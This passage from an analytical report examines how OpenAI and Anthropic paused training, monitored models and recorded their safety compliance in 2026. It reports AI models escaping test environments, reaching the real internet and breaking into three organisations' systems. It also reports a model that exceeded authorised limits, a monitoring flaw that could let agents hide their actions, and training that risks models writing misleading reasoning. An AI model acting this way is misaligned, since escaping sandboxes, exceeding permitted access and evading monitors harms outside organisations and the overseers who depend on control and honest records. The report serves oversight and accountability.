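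A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, some of which let them reach the live internet. The pause gave OpenAI a chance to fix these weaknesses before training resumed.

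Anthropic took similar steps, though it has published less detail about them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. This is consistent with its earlier view that it had no need to pause, if by that it meant a general halt to training. It also moved about 150 engineers to safety and security work. In October its prospectus disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A company can be sued over misleading statements in a prospectus, so this disclosure is fairly strong evidence that the delay happened.

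Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also discusses the decision.

### Whether the pauses followed a plan

OpenAI had committed to slowing or stopping development if it could not make a system safe enough, and it wrote in September that it "put this commitment into action" with its August pause, after the Hugging Face incident. This account has some support, because one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for slowing down was evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level, a threshold already in its Preparedness Framework.

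But the details suggest that OpenAI improvised much of its response. It defined the stricter security requirements for resuming each kind of work in the weeks after the incident. It had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest activities, and had not covered every training run in which a model could use tools. It also concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. Under its plan, the company would in effect stop if things became too dangerous, but it learned where the danger was only through an incident.

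The September pause followed an incident as well. Anthropic's steps in August came after it disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, although the timing alone doesn't prove that one led to the other. The shelved release is the best evidence of a plan that worked, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and gave up a product launch before any customer had used the model. But this happened within three months of the Hugging Face attack, when the company was probably more cautious than usual.

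The changes at both companies could still fade, like the safety campaigns that Rasmussen distrusted. Evidence from the last three months of 2026 can show only whether the changes continued after the initial alarm had passed.

OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's account of 18 November describes safety cases that can slow a release.

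The decision to restart training still belonged to OpenAI alone. In October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Under the US Navy's SUBSAFE rules, a submarine could not be certified if its fixes had not been independently verified.

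### Where the pressure comes from

Anthropic does not seem to be short of cash. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. OpenAI is using up money much faster. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report by The Information based on unnamed sources. If investors became less willing to cover such losses, safety teams would probably face the kind of budget cuts seen in other industries.

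For now, chips and time are probably scarcer than money. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it has to book much of its computing power years before it knows how much customers will want. A chip running a safety test cannot serve a customer or train the next model. AI developers in a boom therefore face much the same temptation to put output ahead of safety as metal mines do when prices are high, even when they have plenty of money.

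Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could add pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts, a pressure that Caskey and Ozel linked to injuries in other industries. The company's legal structure offers some protection. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the board, and the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. These arrangements make it easier for directors to defend expensive safety work, but they do not require any particular level of spending on it.

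### What the published figures measure

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Automatic detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine what the model did and alert staff to serious problems. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

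This 20% is measured against the computing power used by the monitored work, not OpenAI's total, and is separate from the 20% in the 2023 pledge. If monitored work used 30 of the company's 100 units of computing power, the monitoring would need six more. The figure is an average, and OpenAI notes that the amount needed varies substantially between kinds of work.

Still, this spending has a better chance of surviving than the 2023 pledge did. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models above a certain capability, so the spending grows with the work and no team has to request it each quarter. But the company can save money by narrowing the requirement or using cheaper detectors, and outsiders might not notice either change.

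| Figure | What it counts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (OpenAI, 2023) | Computing power secured by July 2023, for use over four years | The total, the yearly schedule and a list of work that qualifies |
| 1 to 2% (the New Yorker, as reported by Tech Brew) | The Superalignment team's share | The base and the period |
| About 25 people (Kahn) | The remaining members of that team in May 2024 | Safety staff elsewhere in OpenAI |
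| Roughly 20% (OpenAI, 2026) | Extra computing power for monitoring, relative to the work monitored | How much of OpenAI's work is monitored |
| About 150 engineers (Anthropic, 2026) | Staff transferred to safety and security | How long they stayed, and what work they left |
| $8.95 billion (Anthropic, first half of 2026) | All computing and infrastructure | The share for safety |

Neither company appears to publish regular figures for its safety staff, its safety budget or the share of its computing power that goes to safety research. Such figures would need careful definitions. Stopping hackers from stealing a model protects the public and the company's property, and training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A developer that counted all of this work could report a large safety budget without doing any research on the most serious risks.

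PG&E's spending reports to its regulator are a possible model for better disclosure. Each quarter, an AI developer could publish the chip-hours planned and used for a named list of safety projects, and the tests those projects finished. It would have to keep the list the same each quarter or explain any changes. With such figures for 2023 and 2024, OpenAI could have shown whether other teams were getting the computing power that the Superalignment team was not getting.

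## How AI developers record and check their own compliance

Outsiders learn about most errors in AI developers' safety records only when a developer discloses them. Since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed several, including filters that did not run on some traffic and test environments with an open connection to the internet. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year, but the developers will pay them, as polluting plants in Gujarat once paid their own auditors.

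### What a complete record would contain

To show that it follows its framework, a developer would have to record the tests it ran, its judgement on each danger threshold, the safeguards in force and any exceptions it allowed. Developers publish some of this in system cards, which accompany new models and mainly report test results. Anthropic also publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. The table compares what an outsider would need to check compliance with what Anthropic promises to put in those reports in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

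| Record | What an outsider would need | What Anthropic promises to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | The date, the exact version of the model, how hard testers tried and the result | Evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, including test results |
| Thresholds judged | The decision, the evidence and who decided | Its reasoning, and whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold |
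| Safeguards in force | When each one ran, on which traffic, and proof that it worked | The safeguards in place on a given date, and how effective they are |
| Exceptions | Who asked, who approved, why and for how long | "Noteworthy" departures from the practices in its previous report |

Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy. The safeguards column also covers only a single day, up to 30 days before publication. A reader can learn that a filter existed on that day, but would need a log to know whether it had been running on every channel for the previous three months.

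The policy provides some internal checks. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, so many people might recognise a false statement in it. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The company investigates, documents what it finds and updates its board every quarter. It must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but the policy says only that it "may" tell the public.

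### Missed steps under Anthropic's policy

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished its latest set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy, although the policy's wording arguably required an update. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a task several times and keeping the best attempt.

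The last of these matters most, because a record can accurately show that a test took place even if the test was too easy to pass. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. Testers who let it try once would probably see it fail, but it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

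The company responded to the late tests by extending the deadline from three months to six. This may have been sensible, since it had used the three extra days to improve the tests. But a company that relaxes a rule after breaking it will report fewer breaches even if it works the same way as before.

Anthropic dropped part of a 2023 commitment, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company had promised to define tests for the warning signs of its next danger level before training models at the current one, but a later policy included the thresholds without the detailed tests. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined process for changing the policy, which requires the board's approval. Anthropic keeps old versions on its website, so readers can find the change by comparing them, but someone who checks compliance only against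 the current version would miss it.

A smaller correction concerned an overstated description of testing in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing the report, Anthropic clarified that testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, rather than the whole system.

### Safeguards that did not work as intended

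The next table lists larger errors that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed.

| What was supposed to be true | What was true | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training rewards ignored a model's written reasoning | The reward system could see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes | Through the training of three models | Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report on one of them |
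| OpenAI's graders did not see the written reasoning | Some did | Parts of the training of several models | OpenAI built a system to search for the error |
| Anthropic's filters blocked help with biological weapons | They did not run on one group of platforms | May 2025 to April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report |
| Models in Anthropic's hacking tests had no internet access | Some did | At least April to July 2026 | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident |

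The first two errors concern the reasoning that current models usually write out before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If training rewards depend partly on this text, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good while its behaviour stays the same. The written reasoning is a kind of record, and rewarding it creates the same pressure to distort the record that Donald Campbell described when people are judged against targets.

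Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three times Anthropic failed to keep its models' reasoning away from the reward system. With an early model, Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to keep them separate. A technical error later exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Another error exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of episodes and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

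Redwood argues that someone who inspected 100 random samples of what the reward system received would probably have caught the 8% error. The formula for back-checks supports this, giving a chance above 99.9% of finding at least one affected sample. For the 0.01% error, the chance would have been at most 1%, and raising it to 95% would have required about 30,000 samples. The checker would also have had to sample every kind of training task, because the 8% error affected only computer use, office work and a few scientific tasks and would not have appeared in a sample of coding tasks.

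Redwood, an outsider, guesses that a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Redwood adds that Anthropic relied little on written reasoning in its argument that the models were safe, and probably took more care over the parts it did rely on. Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that the reward system had also seen the reasoning in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, according to an article carried by Webull, a trading platform. The company aims to reduce this to below 0.1% with new controls.

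Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI found its own errors by building an automatic detector and running it on past training. OpenAI's post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, reports no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less revealing, though OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. An automatic scan can cover every training run and catch errors too rare to show up reliably in a sample of 100, but it finds only the kind of error its designers had in mind.

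The longest gap was in Anthropic's biological filters. The company began deploying models with these filters in May 2025, but for the next eleven months the filters did not run on the platforms where people give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of these exchanges were presumably harmless, and Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. That reassurance depends on how well the company searched afterwards, because the filters that would normally have blocked misuse were off. Anthropic also acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

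During those months, the company could have truthfully said that the models it offered to customers had these filters, and nobody reading that statement could have known about the gap on the other platforms. Testing the filter once on each platform would have revealed the gap on the first day.

### The misconfigured tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack by asking it to break into simulated computer systems. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during such tests. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, believed that the test environments had no internet access, and Anthropic told the models this in their instructions. The environments did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding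 between the two companies.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later, found the first signs the same day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day, it had identified all three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. The two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to contact had not noticed anything.

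The speed of the search suggests the evidence had been easy to find for months. Unlike the steel tests in Tacoma, the transcripts were accurate, but nobody had read them with this question in mind. Reading a small random sample would probably not have helped, because only six runs led to the break-ins, and a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Testing the connection itself would have worked much better. Anthropic accepts that it should have checked every route to the internet before the tests began and monitored the runs as they happened.

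Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. According to its later assessment, in August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but by the end of August it attributed them to both poor operational security and problems with the models' behaviour. In the later assessment, it reported worrying misalignment in one model, which had continued despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

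It remains unclear whether anyone noticed something odd before 23 July. The US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic about this again in a follow-up letter, saying the company had not answered, and also asked about its network logs. He had some reason to persist, because an internal team at OpenAI had seen models communicating without permission in late May, but nobody had explained the significance to the people who could have acted.

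The incidents also cast doubt on the assurances in Anthropic's August risk report. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low (up from very low in February), partly because it expected its monitoring to reveal serious problems. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company did not notice its models were on the open internet until OpenAI's incident prompted it to look. Automatic monitors now cover much of what Anthropic's models do inside the company, and staff read about 50 of the flagged cases a week. Such monitoring could have revealed the open connections only if it covered the outside partner's test environments.

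### Why more disclosure can look like worse compliance

Most of these errors come from Anthropic, which publishes long reports on its own failures. This does not show that it is the least careful developer, because a company that published nothing would have no errors to list. The August report discloses other lapses, including one in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz thought better of the company after reading it, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected to hear about all of them.

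Penalising a developer for each error it admits would therefore discourage disclosure, just as the demand for zero late tickets gave PG&E's staff a reason to hide late ones. A better comparison would run the same checks at every company and count the errors found. Developers' own reports cannot provide this, because each company chooses what to check.

### Outside scores

Researchers without access to internal records can still score what companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) used detailed criteria to score companies' public conduct against eight commitments they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17%.

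The commitments were hard to apply consistently. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 limited most of their promises to models more powerful than any then available in the industry. The eight that joined in September limited theirs to models more powerful than each company's own best model. A September signatory with weaker models could therefore have duties for a model that the July wording would have exempted.

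Such scores measure disclosure, which is only partly related to safety work. A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret from thieves may score zero, and a clearly described safeguard may get full credit even if it doesn't work. In August 2025, for example, a scorer could fairly have given Anthropic credit for its biological filters, although they were not running on its feedback platforms. The scores are still useful for finding companies that have published no policy and for checking whether companies have kept promises to publish.

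Reviewers can also assess the argument behind a developer's safety claims. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI systems automating research. METR thought a staff survey cited in the report was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. This criticism of the reasoning does not show that the conclusion was wrong.

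Access to redacted passages also helps outside reviewers. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic showed METR all the text it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers models that have passed a high threshold for automating research and leaves out important information. The company's trust can request a review at any other time, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

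### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026).

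OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI's staff may always have intended this reading, but outsiders have no way to check, because the company explained the unclear rule on the day it relied on that explanation. Even a perfect record of the safeguards in force would not settle the dispute, which is about what the framework required. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint.

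Making frameworks legally binding could also encourage developers to write vaguer commitments. A developer that writes "we will run this test every three months" can break the law by being three days late, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" probably cannot. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by specifying some of the frameworks' contents themselves, such as the date and model version for every required test.

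### Who may check the records

California's law and New York's RAISE Act do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois will require them under SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026.

| Arrangement | Does the checker see internal records? | Who pays? | Are back-checks required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No independent audit | No audit to pay for | No |
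| SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yes, those reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for the largest models since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model | The Commission, presumably, for tests it orders | No, but it can order tests |
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | Reviewers see the report almost without redactions, but not necessarily the data behind it | The policy does not specify | No |
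| Anthropic's roughly annual review of its procedures | The policy does not specify | Anthropic, which commissions it | No |
| Embedded evaluators | As agreed with the company | As agreed with the company | No |

The Illinois audit applies to developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must assess whether the company complies with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. Assessing the controls could be more valuable, because it might lead the auditor to ask who verifies that test environments are sealed. An auditor who looks only at compliance might just confirm that the company has published a framework and filed its reports.

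The Act tries to protect the auditor's independence. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer except the fee, which must not depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the client. The Act includes neither random assignment of auditors nor payment from a central pool, which together removed most of that incentive in Gujarat.

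Random assignment may also be difficult if few firms are qualified. The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety, and most people who have it work for AI developers or for small organisations that depend on good relations with them. Anthropic's policy is that outside reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for revenue and reputation. A new firm that audits only AI developers under the Illinois law might not meet that standard.

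The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Anthropic averaged more than $3 million an hour in revenue in the first half of 2026. Developers may worry more about publishing the audit results, which the Act also requires according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, particularly if customers or insurers read them.

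The EU has stronger powers because the Commission can have a model tested without relying on an auditor the developer hired, but the Commission still has to decide when to use those powers. In the United States, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that also provides for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they can see tests and safeguards in use rather than reading about them months later. There is some evidence that this helps. A METR staff member who tried to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring found several weaknesses that were new to the company, though none as severe as those it already knew about. OpenAI's four outside organisations might make similar discoveries. But these arrangements are voluntary, and a company could limit what its evaluators see or end their access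 after an unwelcome finding. An evaluator who works beside the same staff every day may also become reluctant to criticise them.

None of these arrangements clearly requires anyone to repeat a random sample of the developer's own checks. Doing so would be fairly simple. An outside team could rerun 50 tests on the same version of the model, inspect a few hundred training episodes to see what the reward system received, and try each safeguard on every platform where it is supposed to run. The developer would have to preserve old model versions and test environments. Otherwise the team would have the same problem as the auditors of the mine regulator's warning list, who lacked the old data.
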